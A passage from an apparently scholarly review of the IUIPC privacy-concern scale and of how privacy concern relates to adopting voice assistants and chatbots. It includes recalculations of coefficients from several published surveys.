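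Researchers interested in disclosure would do better to report the subscales separately, but the IUIPC-8 makes this harder. As Groß explains in his 2023 chapter, a subscale with two items can't support a factor analysis of its own. The two control items correlate at 0.56, so the product of their loadings must be 0.56. Many pairs fit, such as 0.8 and 0.7 or 0.75 and 0.75. The collection subscale doesn't have this problem because it has four items.

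### Measurement error and the privacy paradox

Groß's main worry is that low reliability, which weakens correlations, could make concern look irrelevant to behaviour. A formula gives the size of the effect:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of first measure × reliability of second measure)

If the true correlation between concern and disclosure is −0.30, and the two measures have reliabilities of 0.74 and 0.88, then the observed correlation will on average be

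−0.30 × √(0.74 × 0.88) = −0.24

When the correlation weakens from −0.30 to −0.24, the variance explained falls from 9 percent to about 6. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the correlation, a survey needs about 85 respondents at −0.30 and about 134 at −0.24. Researchers who survey 100 people could easily miss the weaker correlation and conclude that worried users share as much as everyone else, the pattern known as the privacy paradox.

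So measurement error could produce part of the paradox, but the IUIPC's own flaws contribute little. With the same measure of disclosure, a true correlation of −0.30 would appear as −0.23 using the control subscale of the ten-item IUIPC (reliability 0.66) and as −0.24 using the repaired subscale (0.72). For error in the concern scale to shrink −0.30 to −0.05, the scale's reliability would have to be about 0.03, barely above the zero expected from random answers.

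Error in the measure of behaviour may well weaken the observed correlation more than error in the IUIPC does. Whether someone bought an Echo last year is a single decision that depends on their budget, their partner and whether they got one for Christmas. If such a measure had a reliability of 0.30, a true correlation of −0.30 with concern would appear as −0.14. Improving the IUIPC would not make the measure of behaviour more reliable.

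Unreliability is a weak explanation for a near-zero path in a structural equation model, because the model already allows for random error. A badly specified subscale can still distort the result, which is a reason to prefer the IUIPC-8 in this kind of analysis.

Random error weakens correlations but doesn't systematically reverse them. Masur and Ranzini closely replicated three well-known studies of why people share personal information on social network sites. About two thirds of the original effects were again significant and in the same direction. But the negative link between privacy concern and disclosure became positive, so people who worried more disclosed more. Random error can't explain that reversal. Perhaps people who share a great deal have more to worry about.

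### High averages and lasting attitudes

The paradox also has a simpler form, in which nearly everyone claims to care about privacy and nearly everyone gives data away. Because this pattern concerns averages, random error does little to explain it, and the wording of the scale explains more.

Groß counts four uses of the word "privacy" in the questionnaire, most of them in the first three items, where "autonomy" also appears. Such words remind people that they are supposed to care about privacy. No item is reverse-worded, so people who tend to agree with survey statements will get a high score. His British samples averaged about 6, but he concludes that researchers should not call a group especially sensitive about privacy merely because its average exceeds 4, the neutral answer.

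The averages hide a large difference between the items. Estimates in Groß's 2023 chapter imply that about 71 percent of the main sample strongly agreed that companies should disclose how they handle data, but only about 20 percent strongly agreed that it usually bothers them when companies ask for personal information. Removing the third awareness item raised the awareness average from 6.51 to 6.64, so awareness scores on the IUIPC-8 are even closer to the maximum of 7 than on the original scale. In one of Groß's models, the expected score on the item about privacy policies was 6.62 for a respondent with average awareness and 7.75 for someone one unit higher, which is above that maximum.

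Loaded wording would not change correlations with behaviour if it added the same amount to everybody's score. But seven in ten people give the top answer, and no statistical correction can recover the differences among them that this ceiling hides.

Groß reads the IUIPC as a measure of a lasting trait. If this is right, the scale can help predict who will be wary of a new assistant, but it is poor at detecting how people react to one product or one change in the rules. For example, an Echo owner might unplug her speaker after learning that Amazon has abolished local processing, but her answers about what "usually" bothers her with "online companies" may hardly change.

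He bases his reading on the wording, though. A scale can only measure a lasting trait if people give similar answers some months apart, and Groß's 2023 chapter lists consistency over time among the things researchers still need to study.

### What the items leave out

The items also describe situations that are uncommon with assistants. Three of the four collection items are about companies asking for information or the respondent giving it to them, whereas the woman in the earlier example mentioned her tablets to Alexa without being asked. Someone who doesn't mind filling in web forms could still dislike having a microphone in the kitchen.

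None of the ten items is specifically about storage time, accidental recording, bystanders, inference or model training. Respondents can only express a view on these through items about something broader:

| What happens | Closest IUIPC item | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon keeps a transcript for 30 days after a user has told it not to save recordings | Control 1: the right to decide how companies collect, use and share information | How long the company keeps the data |
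| A speaker mistakes "Alex" for its wake word | Collection 4: companies collect too much | Recording that nobody intended |
| The recording includes a visitor's voice | None | People who are not the customer |
| A company infers an illness from questions about tablets | Awareness 3: knowing how companies will use the information (not in the IUIPC-8) | Facts that the user never stated |
| OpenAI trains its models on chats by default | Awareness 1: companies should disclose how they process and use data | Whether the respondent minds the training |

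The last row is the most awkward because users with different views can give the same answer. OpenAI discloses that it trains on chats. A user who thinks that disclosure is enough and a user who hates the training can both strongly agree that companies should disclose what they do.

In *Privacy and smart speakers*, Lutz and Newlands (2021) instead designed a questionnaire specifically for these devices. They started from Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which holds that a flow of information is acceptable if it follows the norms of the setting in which people shared it. A patient expects her doctor to know her diagnosis but would object if the doctor told her neighbour. Because it matters who receives the information, Lutz and Newlands measured seven concerns, each about a different possible source of intrusion: the speaker itself, other members of the household, strangers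 such as hackers, the manufacturer, contractors who listen to recordings, outside developers of apps, and the government.

A survey of 367 people in Britain in late 2019 focused on the 336 who mainly used an Amazon Echo or a Google Home. Respondents rated each risk from 1 (no concern at all) to 5 (very high concern). Other household members worried them least, with averages of 1.69 among Echo users and 1.78 among Google Home users. Contractors (3.14 and 2.93) and outside developers (3.14 and 3.15) worried them most. The highest-scoring item was about contractors listening to private conversations.

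Groß's British samples, recruited on the same website a couple of months earlier, averaged about 6 out of 7 on the IUIPC. Lutz and Newlands asked people how concerned they were about particular risks from a device they used, and the answers were typically low to moderate. The comparison is loose, because Lutz and Newlands surveyed people who had already chosen to use a speaker and the answer options differed. But it fits the suspicion that a high IUIPC score largely reflects agreement with principles.

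Lutz and Newlands also measured how often people protected their privacy. Hardly anyone did so regularly. About half never turned the speaker off when they weren't using it, and 72 percent never turned it off for serious or private conversations. Worries about contractors and developers were the strongest, but they did not significantly predict protective behavior once the model included the other concerns. Worry about the manufacturer was associated with muting or unplugging the speaker and with deleting recordings. Worry about household members, though rare, was associated with deleting recordings and with guarded speech near the device.

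When Lutz and Newlands merged the four concerns about organisations into one index, it predicted none of the three kinds of protection, while an index of the other three concerns predicted all of them. This suggests a gap in the IUIPC, because its collection and awareness items are about companies in general and no items cover other people in the home. Researchers who relied on it could conclude that concern doesn't affect how people behave around a speaker, when concern about a husband or a flatmate does. However, the survey covers only one country in 2019 and relies on self-reported behaviour.

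### Rival scales and the case for a general one

Other general scales fill some of these gaps. Tamara Dinev and Paul Hart published their Internet Privacy Concerns scale in the same year as the IUIPC. According to Groß, it has two core parts. Abuse is worry that someone will misuse information submitted online, and finding is worry about being observed and having private facts found out. The second part is much closer than anything in the IUIPC to what might worry someone about a device that listens or a chatbot that draws conclusions. It also does not use the word "privacy".

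Hong and Thong's *Internet Privacy Concerns* (2013) introduced a different scale of the same name and tested it in four online surveys of nearly 4,000 people. The scale combines the IUIPC's three subscales with three found only in the older CFIP (errors, improper access and secondary use). According to Groß's 2023 chapter, Hong and Thong also reworded questions so that they more consistently express concern, which addresses the IUIPC's mixture of principles and worries. The added subscales let people whose only fear is hackers report it, but they make the questionnaire longer. Lopez and Hess (2020) retested the scale in a paper also titled *Internet Privacy Concerns* and proposed a "parsimonious" measure to go with it.

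Scales with similar names can measure different things. In 2007, Tom Buchanan and colleagues published a scale of online privacy concern that focuses on concrete risks. Its scores correlated at only 0.25 with the IUIPC, so the two shared about 6 percent of their variance. A researcher who finds that concern on one scale predicts chatbot use can therefore infer little about whether concern on the other does.

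Researchers have good reason to keep using one general scale, despite its faults. With the original wording, they can compare Echo owners with ChatGPT users, and either group with people who use neither. Questions about a particular product also go out of date quickly. An item about Alexa's local processing would have made sense in February 2025 but not in April. The general scale is also shorter than a product-specific one. Lutz and Newlands used between four and eight items for each of their seven concerns, so their measure has at least 28 items, all about smart speakers. The IUIPC-8 takes a minute or two, which leaves room in the survey for questions about trust, usefulness and other factors that might explain adoption.

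Anyone proposing a separate scale for AI systems also has to show that it measures something new. *Read My Lips No New Constructs* (2025), a paper on industrial psychology, requires a new construct to differ from existing ones both in its definition and in how people answer its items. Worry about model training or about bystanders easily meets the first requirement. To test the second, researchers would have to give the new items and an established scale to the same people. If nearly everyone who objects to OpenAI training on their chats also scores high on collection, the two scales measure largely the same thing. The new scale would be justified if the answers diverged and the new items improved predictions of what people type into ChatGPT beyond those made with the IUIPC-8 alone.

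## Surveys of voice assistant adoption

In surveys of voice assistant adoption, privacy concerns seem to be only weakly related to current users' plans, and more closely related to whether non-users start using an assistant. Hardly any of these surveys include the IUIPC, so they can't be used to tell whether a product-specific scale predicts better than the IUIPC does.

Researchers also ran these surveys before Amazon and Google rebuilt their assistants around generative AI, so the results reflect people's views of simpler products.

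### An Indian survey of 252 people

Vimalkumar, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Okay Google, What About My Privacy?*, surveyed 252 people in India in February and March 2020. Of these, 228 came from two leading management schools, and the other 24 answered through social networks such as LinkedIn. About 86 percent were under 35, and 63 percent were men. The questionnaire was in English, which excluded much of the Indian population. The survey targeted people who already used Siri, Alexa or a similar assistant. Since 72 percent had Android phones and the usage questions asked about phones, most answers probably describe phone assistants rather than smart speakers.

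Vimalkumar and colleagues based their survey model on UTAUT2, adding perceived privacy risk, privacy concern and trust. They left out habit because they thought assistants were too new for people to have formed one. Respondents rated 35 statements from 1 to 5. They also reported when they had last used an assistant on their phone for alarms, reminders, weather and news.

The risk items cover what may happen to the data, for example that companies may sell them or that someone may misuse them. The concern items cover whether this worries the respondent. The risk and concern items on misuse are nearly the same question, but respondents averaged 3.71 for the statement that someone may misuse their data and 3.36 for being concerned about misuse. Some of them seem to have thought misuse likely without being very worried about it.

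### Where the concern items came from

Weiss and colleagues later gave this survey as an example of the IUIPC in use, but it contains none of the ten IUIPC items. Its four concern items cover misuse of the information that a user submits, what others might do with it, uses of it that the respondent didn't foresee, and somebody finding private information through the assistant. None covers control over the data, being told what happens to them, or how much companies collect.

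The questions look much more like the scale by Dinev and Hart, whose two core parts cover misuse and having private facts found out. Vimalkumar and colleagues say they took their privacy variables, and the links between them, from Dinev and Hart's work. The source of the exact wording is less clear. For the items on risk, concern and trust, they cite four other publications, including the one that introduced the CFIP, an older scale about companies' handling of records. In their systematic review, *Evaluating Privacy, Security, and Trust Perceptions in Conversational AI*, Leschanowsky, Rech and colleagues (2024) therefore count the survey among only three that cite the CFIP. But typical CFIP items state what companies ought to do, and none of these four items does.

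Vimalkumar and colleagues cite Malhotra, Kim and Agarwal twice, once for the definition of privacy risk and once as evidence that risk increases concern. In the IUIPC's causal model, however, concern increases perceived risk. Both orders could be right, because the two teams mean different things by concern. A woman with a lasting wariness of online companies may therefore expect harm from Google Assistant, and that expectation may then make her worry about it in particular.

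The Indian survey therefore cites the IUIPC but does not use it. Readers who mistake it for an IUIPC survey could conclude from its weak result for concern that lasting wariness about privacy has little to do with adoption, but the survey never measured that wariness.

### What predicted the intention to use an assistant

Perceived risk had a path coefficient of 0.657 to concern and −0.565 to trust, so people who expected misuse were more worried and less trusting. The links to adoption were much weaker for concern and risk than for enjoyment or usefulness:

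| Variable | Correlation with intention | Path coefficient to intention | p-value of the path | Correlation with reported use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment | 0.708 | 0.504 | below 0.001 | 0.398 |
| Usefulness | 0.626 | 0.370 | below 0.001 | 0.471 |
| Value for money | 0.612 | 0.138 | 0.020 | 0.307 |
| Trust | 0.550 | 0.188 | 0.026 | 0.381 |
| Opinion of people who matter | 0.522 | 0.212 | below 0.001 | 0.326 |
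| Practical support | 0.481 | 0.203 | 0.001 | 0.347 |
| Ease of use | 0.408 | −0.311 | 0.002 | 0.394 |
| Privacy concern | −0.304 | −0.137 | 0.080 | −0.057 |
| Perceived privacy risk | −0.285 | 0.070 | 0.444 | −0.128 |

Vimalkumar and colleagues treat the path from privacy concern to intention as unsupported because its p-value is above 0.05. They write that the result at first suggested that Indian users "do not care about privacy" when they adopt an assistant, but the estimate is too imprecise to support that conclusion. The p-value implies a standard error of about 0.08, so the true coefficient could plausibly lie anywhere between −0.29 and 0.02. That range includes no link at all, but also a link at least as strong as the one between the opinions of people who matter to the user and intention (0.212).

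By the same calculation, the coefficient for trust could lie between 0.02 and 0.35. Of the two, only trust was significant at the 5 percent level, but the estimates are similar in size, and a survey of 252 people is too small to show that trust matters more than concern.

### Predictors that overlap

The path coefficient from ease of use to intention to use an assistant is −0.311, which looks implausible. People who found an assistant easy to use were more likely to plan to use it (the correlation is 0.408), and UTAUT2 predicts a positive path. Vimalkumar and colleagues describe the negative sign as expected. They may have read the variable as the effort that an assistant demands, but participants rated their agreement that the assistant is easy to learn and use, so a high score means little effort.

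Overlap between the predictors probably explains the sign. Ease of use correlates at 0.743 with usefulness, so the two variables contain much of the same information. In a model with only these two predictors, the coefficient for ease of use would be

(0.408 − 0.743 × 0.626) / (1 − 0.743²) = −0.13

The numerator is the correlation between ease and intention, minus the part that ease shares with usefulness. Because usefulness is much more closely related to intention, the shared part is larger than the correlation and the result is negative. Enjoyment and practical support also overlap with ease of use, and including them may well lower its coefficient further. The negative coefficient is no reason for Google to make its assistant harder to use, because it describes people who find an assistant easier than others do but no more useful or enjoyable, and there can't be many of them.

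The privacy variables have the same problem. Perceived risk has a negative correlation with intention but a slightly positive path coefficient. Concern has a correlation of −0.304 with intention but a path coefficient of only −0.137. Much of this drop is due to trust, which correlates with concern at −0.447. In a model with only concern and trust, the coefficient for concern would be about −0.07.

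Concern may still be important, depending on which beliefs cause which. If concern about misuse makes people distrust an assistant, and distrust makes them avoid it, then the part of the correlation that runs through trust is an effect of concern, and a coefficient that holds trust constant leaves it out. The total effect of concern could be close to the full −0.30 if concern came first and shaped all the other beliefs, but it would be nearer to −0.14 if distrust or expected misuse came first. Respondents answered all the questions at one sitting, so the survey can't show which came first.

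Vimalkumar and colleagues also conclude that perceived risk affects intention only through concern and trust. Their coefficients allow a check of how much runs through each:

| Route from perceived risk to intention | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Through concern | 0.657 × −0.137 | −0.09 |
| Through trust | −0.565 × 0.188 | −0.11 |
| Through trust and then usefulness | −0.565 × 0.328 × 0.370 | −0.07 |
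| Direct | 0.070 | 0.07 |

The direct and indirect links add up to about −0.19, so people who expected misuse were noticeably less keen to use an assistant, even though the direct link is close to zero. About two thirds of the indirect link runs through trust. The link through concern depends on a path that Vimalkumar and colleagues treat as unsupported.

### Does usefulness cancel out concern?

To explain the weak path from concern to intention, Vimalkumar and colleagues split the respondents into two groups by how useful they expected an assistant to be. The path was −0.209 (p = 0.015) in the group with low expectations and −0.019 (p = 0.904) in the group with high expectations. They see this as confirmation of the privacy calculus, in which people accept the loss of privacy if they find an assistant useful and are put off if they don't.

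But they report no test of the difference between the two groups. A coefficient can be significant in one group and not in the other even if the true values are equal. The reported p-values imply standard errors of roughly 0.09 and 0.16. The difference between the coefficients is 0.19, and its standard error is

√(0.09² + 0.16²) = 0.18

The difference is only about one standard error, and chance alone would produce a difference at least this large nearly 30% of the time. In the group with high expectations, the true coefficient could plausibly be between −0.33 and 0.29, a range that includes the other group's −0.209. This calculation is rough, because p-values and standardised coefficients don't correspond exactly, but the result isn't close to significance. Vimalkumar and colleagues also thought of the split only after seeing the weak result, which increases the risk that they were explaining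 a chance pattern.

Even a real difference between the two groups' coefficients would not be a good test of the privacy calculus. In its simplest form, the theory says that people subtract expected risks from expected benefits. A given amount of worry then lowers everyone's intention to use an assistant equally, so the theory predicts equal coefficients in the two groups. People with high expectations still use the assistant because their intention was higher to begin with. Unequal coefficients would suggest that people who like an assistant stop considering the privacy risk.

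Another explanation is that people who find an assistant very useful tend to report a strong intention to keep using it. When nearly everyone in a group plans to continue, there is little variation in intention for privacy concern to explain.

### Plans and actual use

Privacy concern correlated at only −0.057 with reported use, compared with −0.304 with intention to use an assistant. Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain that gap in a survey of this size. Worried respondents were less likely to plan to use an assistant, but they had used one about as recently as everyone else.

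This could be the privacy paradox, but the measure of use makes me-too explanations easy to find.

The four tasks were setting alarms, setting reminders, checking the weather and getting news. Most of these reveal little about a person, so someone who would never ask Google Assistant about an illness could still ask it about the weather. The questions also measure how recently people used each function, not how often.

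The measure can, however, detect some relationships, since use correlated with usefulness at 0.471 and with trust at 0.381. If concern were linked about as strongly to these everyday tasks, the survey would almost certainly have found it. Worried users may still avoid more personal tasks, which the questionnaire doesn't cover.

The choice of respondents may matter more than the choice of tasks. If people adopt an assistant only when its benefits outweigh their worry, then very worried users must find it unusually helpful, and they may use it as often as users with no worries. Among users, concern would hardly predict frequency of use, even though it had kept many other worried people from starting. A survey of users can't detect that effect because it leaves out the people who never started.

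### People who don't use an assistant

Liao, Vitak and colleagues (2019) included both groups in *Understanding the Role of Privacy and Trust in Intelligent Personal Assistant Adoption*. In January 2018 they invited random samples of 3,000 staff at each of two American universities, and they analysed 1,160 responses. The sample is larger and older than the Indian one (the average age was 38) but just as well educated (92 percent had at least a bachelor's degree). Fewer than one in five of those invited took part, and the reward, a chance to win an Amazon gift card, may not have appealed to people who avoid Amazon.

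Liao and colleagues base their work on social contract theory, as Malhotra and colleagues did for the IUIPC, but they neither use nor cite the IUIPC. They measured privacy attitudes with four other scales, all answered from 1 to 5:

- Seven items of their own on concern about assistants, for example that the device is always listening or that other people might use it to make purchases.
- Four items of their own on confidence that companies keep assistant data private and secure.
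- An existing 11-item scale of general privacy concern, with items such as private messages becoming public.
- An existing eight-item scale on mobile apps. One item, about apps collecting too much information, closely resembles the fourth collection item of the IUIPC.

The results are odds ratios. An odds ratio of 0.61 means that one extra point on the scale multiplies the odds of owning a home assistant by 0.61, with the other variables held constant. About 29 percent of respondents owned one. For a person with that chance of ownership, one more point of concern would reduce it to about 20 percent. In the table, an asterisk marks ratios that are significant at the 5 percent level. The last two columns compare people who didn't own a home assistant with those who were sure they would never buy one.

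| Scale | Uses an assistant on the phone | Owns a home assistant | Might buy one | Will probably buy one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concern about assistants | 0.93 | 0.61* | 0.79* | 0.81 |
| Confidence in companies' handling of assistant data | 1.36* | 1.31* | 1.67* | 2.14* |
| General privacy concern | 0.83* | 1.02 | 1.45* | 1.69* |
| Concern about mobile apps | 1.02 | 1.41* | 0.77 | 0.98 |

People who were more concerned about assistants were clearly less likely to own a smart speaker, but concern had almost no link with using Siri or its equivalent on a phone. One reason may be that the assistant comes with the phone, whereas someone has to bring a speaker into the home. Concern was also negatively linked to future purchases. The ratio for probable buyers (0.81) is nearly the same as the significant ratio next to it (0.79), but it isn't significant itself, and only about 53 people said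 they would probably buy a speaker, too few for a precise estimate.

General privacy concern had the opposite sign. Among people without a speaker, those with more general concern were more open to buying one when the model controlled for their concern about assistants. Liao and colleagues don't report the plain correlations, so this may be another case of overlapping predictors. General and specific concern are likely to go together. The coefficient for general concern then describes unusual people who worry about privacy in general but not about assistants, so it doesn't show that people who worry more about privacy are more open to buying a speaker overall.

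The positive link between concern about mobile apps and owning a speaker could have a similar cause. The scale also includes statements of fact, such as that someone monitors the phone's location at least part of the time. People who know a lot about technology may both agree with such statements and enjoy buying gadgets.

These reversals matter for the IUIPC because it is a general scale. In a model that also includes questions about Alexa, its coefficient may be close to zero or even have the wrong sign, although the scale would predict adoption reasonably well by itself. Comparing a general scale with a specific one therefore requires both the simple correlations and the coefficients from the joint model.

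Of the four measures, only confidence in the companies was significantly linked to every outcome. Average confidence was just 1.94 out of 5, so Liao and colleagues overstate it when they describe users as highly confident. Users were probably only less doubtful than non-users, and some may have become more confident after using an assistant. Owning a device doesn't always reflect a decision about privacy, since 47 percent of owners had received theirs as a gift. When people without an active phone assistant explained in their own words the main reason they didn't have one, only 7 percent mentioned privacy.

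Farooq, Jeske and colleagues (2022), in *Voice Assistants*, compared users and non-users more directly by surveying 119 people in Ireland and Finland with a questionnaire based on UTAUT2 and privacy concern. Concern predicted whether the 65 non-users intended to start using an assistant, but not whether the 54 users intended to continue. According to Leschanowsky and colleagues, the concern items came from a 2011 study of trust in online travel shopping, so this survey did not use the IUIPC either.

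The pattern fits the idea that worry mainly keeps people from starting to use voice assistants, and it agrees with the results from India and the United States. But it is weak evidence by itself. With 54 users, a survey has only about a 60 percent chance of detecting a true correlation of −0.30, and a lower chance in a model with several overlapping predictors. As with the split by usefulness, a significant result in one group and a non-significant one in the other doesn't show that the groups differ. The abstract also inconsistently lists ease of use both as a predictor for non-users and among the variables that did not predict intention.

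### How rarely surveys use the IUIPC

Leschanowsky and colleagues provide the best available count of the instruments researchers use. They searched five databases up to June 2023, followed up the references, and selected 100 papers on how people perceive the privacy and security of voice assistants and chatbots. For each quantitative study, they list the source its authors cite for their questions.

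Their list contains 40 measures of privacy concern from 30 papers. Seven of the measures come from Lutz and Newlands. Five papers base their concern items on the IUIPC, citing either Malhotra, Kim and Agarwal or Groß. That makes it the most common source on the list, ahead of the CFIP with three papers, but only because the papers draw on so many different sources. Six papers name no source.

Two of the five papers are about chatbots, and the other three are about voice assistants. Abdi and colleagues studied norms for sharing data with home assistants, Abrokwa and colleagues compared the attitudes of people who own different phones and speakers, and Seymour tested how explanations change people's views of an assistant. None of these three appears in the review's tables of adoption models, so the review contains no adoption model for voice assistants that took its concern items from the IUIPC.

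The citations don't show how many items these three papers used, so even they may not have used the full scale. Researchers often shorten scales. Leschanowsky and colleagues mention one team that used only one of the four CFIP subscales and another that used three items from a thirteen-item scale. They warn that such changes can invalidate existing evidence of a scale's reliability and validity.

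Wang, Bolling and colleagues (2019) used all ten IUIPC items in *Technology to Support Aging in Place*, a study of home technology that was not limited to voice assistants. The 31 participants, aged 67 to 94, lived in a San Diego retirement community and took part in group discussions about technology that could help them live independently, including connected devices and robots. Many found their existing devices hard to use, and the group's suggested improvements included speech-activated tools. Participants also wanted to understand and control the data that such devices collect.

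The people in this study are more like the woman with the blood pressure tablets than management students are, but the study can't show whether a high IUIPC score makes someone less likely to accept an assistant. Wang and colleagues didn't fit an adoption model. Two participants left the privacy questionnaire blank, and a sample of 29 has only about a one in three chance of detecting a correlation of −0.30. Participants also filled in the questionnaire after a discussion that covered privacy, which may have raised their scores. They had volunteered for a session on technology, so people who wanted nothing to do with technology probably stayed away.

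### Findings across the literature

About a third of the 100 papers in the review examine adoption, mostly with TAM, UTAUT2 or a related model. Their results conflict. Leschanowsky and colleagues describe several that bear on voice assistants:

| Study | Finding |
|---|---|
| García de Blanes Sebastián and colleagues (2022) | Trust predicted intention, but perceived privacy risk did not |
| Pal, Roy and colleagues (2022) | Perceived risk predicted concern and trust, but trust did not predict intention |
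| Buteau and Lee (2021) | People with more privacy concern had less favourable attitudes to using voice assistants |
| Cao and colleagues (2022) | Perceived privacy risk predicted adoption intention among Airbnb guests |
| McLean and Osei-Frimpong (2019) | Perceived privacy risk weakened the link between an assistant's benefits and its use |

The findings conflict partly because researchers model privacy differently, treating it as an initial cause, a mediator, or a moderator of other links. The Indian data show how much the coefficient for concern depends on what else the model includes. The studies also measure different outcomes. Buteau and Lee found a negative link between privacy concern and attitudes, but someone can dislike the idea of a listening device and still use one.

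Culture is a less convincing explanation. Vimalkumar and colleagues contrast their results with earlier work on Western consumers and stress that India is more collectivist. But they surveyed only Indians, most of them at elite management schools, so they can't separate the effect of culture from the effects of respondents' age, education or phones. Farooq and colleagues also found no link between concern and intention among users in Ireland and Finland.

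Leschanowsky and colleagues suggest that perceived risk may affect adoption through trust, and they recommend more consistent models. They also argue that privacy concern is a lasting trait, so researchers evaluating a particular system should measure perceived risk and can neglect concern. This makes some sense for judging a new mute button, because a trait shouldn't change much when the product does, but less sense for studying adoption, where a lasting trait could help explain why some people buy a speaker and others refuse. Many of the concern scales in their review don't measure a trait anyway. The seven items that Liao and colleagues wrote are about assistants, and responses to them predicted who owned one.

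Research is weakest on people who may have avoided voice assistants because of privacy concerns. In their review, Leschanowsky and colleagues counted 48 papers on privacy and security that recruited users of the technology and only six that recruited non-users. To distinguish concern that deters people from buying a smart speaker from concern that fades once they own one, researchers would have to measure concern before purchase and then follow the same people. The review found only one privacy study that followed participants over time, a two-month trial of smart home devices with older adults.

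## Surveys of chatbot adoption

Researchers have studied privacy less often with chatbots than with voice assistants. Of the 100 papers on privacy and security in the review by Leschanowsky and colleagues, 76 percent focus on speech and 16 percent on text. Most of the chatbot adoption surveys among them cover service chatbots, which let customers of a shop, bank or insurer type a question instead of phoning. In the surveys that report enough detail to check, people who worry more about privacy are somewhat less keen to use the chatbot, but the link nearly disappears when the statistical model also includes trust.

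### The shopping chatbot Emma

*Chatbots in retailers' customer communication* (Rese, Ganster and Baier, 2020) compared two explanations of why people accept a chatbot, using Emma, a shopping assistant developed by the start-up chatShopper. The technology acceptance model (TAM) explains acceptance by usefulness and ease of use. Uses and gratifications theory, which comes from research on mass media, explains it by the needs a medium satisfies, such as enjoyment or passing the time. According to Leschanowsky and colleagues, the two models predicted intention to use the chatbot about equally well.

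Rese, Ganster and Baier also measured privacy concern. Rodríguez Cardona, Janssen and colleagues (2021), in *A Matter of Trust?*, report that it had a significant negative link with the intention to use shopping chatbots, even ones that don't sell products directly. They don't give the size of the coefficient, so the link could be strong or weak.

Rese, Ganster and Baier's Emma survey probably belongs in the "cited only" group. Weiss, Kreuter and Habernal (2023) write in *To Share or Not to Share* that Rese and colleagues "mention" the IUIPC, but Leschanowsky and colleagues trace the survey's privacy items to a 2017 paper by Rauschnabel, Rossmann and tom Dieck. Both accounts are second-hand, and the 2017 scale could itself contain reworded IUIPC items, so settling the question would require comparing the wording of the items.

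Kwangsawad and Jattamart, who surveyed people about chatbot services in 2022, cite the Emma survey as one of two sources for their questions on perceived privacy risk. Their survey may therefore measure expected harm with questions that the Emma survey used to measure worry.

### Insurance, mental health care, shopping and banking

Rodríguez Cardona and colleagues first checked 40 insurers in Germany for chatbots and found six, all of which followed fixed rules. Four had buttons, and only two let the user type a sentence. Three asked for personal data such as a name, date of birth or insurance number, but only two referred to the privacy policy and asked the user to confirm it at the start.

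The IUIPC's collection items are written for companies that ask customers for information. These chatbots do ask for it, so the IUIPC would have suited them better than it suits Alexa or ChatGPT. Rodríguez Cardona and colleagues instead used four items that cover theft of data or identity, unauthorised secondary use, and control over information. Of these subjects, only control has its own subscale in the IUIPC.

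The 215 respondents were internet users in Germany with an average age of 30. All had used a chatbot, but only about 9 percent had used one from an insurer, so most were judging insurers' chatbots without having tried one.

Kelly, Kaye and Oviedo-Trespalacios (2022), in *A Multi-Industry Analysis of the Future Use of AI Chatbots*, surveyed 360 people in Australia between July and December 2020 about AI chatbots in mental health care, online shopping and online banking. They described AI chatbots as a future technology, and the paper appeared two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

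Kelly and colleagues adapted seven privacy items from Dinev and Hart's scale rather than the IUIPC. One item, that shopping online through an AI chatbot would be risky, measures perceived risk as much as worry. Neither survey therefore shows how well the IUIPC predicts adoption.

In both, the path coefficients come from models that include concern, usefulness, ease of use and trust:

| Service | Correlation of concern with intention | Coefficient of concern | Coefficient of usefulness | Coefficient of trust |
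|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance, Germany | −0.28 | −0.02 | 0.55 | 0.21 |
| Mental health care, Australia | −0.23 | 0.03 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| Online shopping, Australia | −0.17 | 0.06 | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| Online banking, Australia | −0.28 | 0.00 | 0.56 | 0.38 |

The correlations are modest but consistently negative, and similar to the −0.30 in the Indian survey of voice assistants. The coefficients for privacy concern are all close to zero. Only the one for shopping is statistically significant, and it is positive, unlike the correlations. With the other variables held constant, people who worried more were slightly keener to shop with a chatbot.

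Usefulness is a far better predictor in every row, but some of its lead may come from overlap between the questions. In the shopping survey, it correlated with intention at 0.86, about as high as one would expect from two questions in the same scale. One item was about whether a chatbot would make shopping online easier, and another was about whether the respondent intended to use one. Someone who has never tried such a chatbot may answer both based on how much they like the idea in general.

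### What happens when trust enters the model

Kelly and colleagues looked into the odd result for shopping by adding the other variables to concern one at a time. The coefficient of concern stayed negative until they added trust. They suggest that the pandemic may be responsible, because Australians took up online shopping while their privacy concerns grew. The correlations provide a simpler explanation. Concern correlated with trust at −0.420, and trust with intention at 0.754. In a model with only these two predictors, the coefficient of concern would be

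(−0.167 + 0.420 × 0.754) / (1 − 0.420²) = 0.18

Concerned people were less keen on the chatbot, but not as much less keen as their low trust would lead one to expect, so the model gives concern a positive coefficient to make up the difference. The same calculation for the other services, with either usefulness or trust as the second predictor, gives:

| Service | Concern alone | With usefulness held constant | With trust held constant |
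|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance | −0.28 | −0.09 | −0.07 |
| Mental health care | −0.23 | −0.07 | 0.06 |
| Online shopping | −0.17 | −0.04 | 0.18 |
| Online banking | −0.28 | −0.18 | 0.19 |

In banking, the clearest case, privacy concern appears to make the same 335 people less inclined to use a chatbot if the researcher controls for usefulness, and more inclined if the researcher controls for trust. The significant result for shopping is fragile for another reason too. Kelly and colleagues removed five outliers from the shopping data because leaving them out changed the findings, and the interval around the coefficient only just excludes zero.

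Their measure of trust makes the overlap worse. One of its two items calls the chatbot a trustworthy channel "for me to share my personal details", which is also a question about privacy. Holding trust constant therefore holds part of privacy concern constant as well, and the coefficient describes people who worry more about privacy than others do but would trust a chatbot with their details just as much. The reverse occurs in Patil and Kulkarni's survey of health chatbots, where the privacy scale includes questions about trustworthiness, as Leschanowsky and colleagues note.

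Other surveys of shopping chatbots fit this explanation. The Emma survey found a significant negative link, and Leschanowsky and colleagues don't list trust among its variables. Kasilingam's survey, from the same year, included both trust and perceived risk, and Rodríguez Cardona and colleagues report that only trust directly influenced intention. The surveys also differ in other ways, so they can't establish that trust makes the difference, but their results are what we would expect from the arithmetic.

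As in the Indian survey, concern may also work through trust. If worry makes people distrust an insurer's chatbot, the path coefficients from the German survey give three routes from concern to intention:

| Route from concern to intention | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Through trust | −0.401 × 0.209 | −0.08 |
| Through trust and then usefulness | −0.401 × 0.376 × 0.550 | −0.08 |
| Direct | −0.020 | −0.02 |

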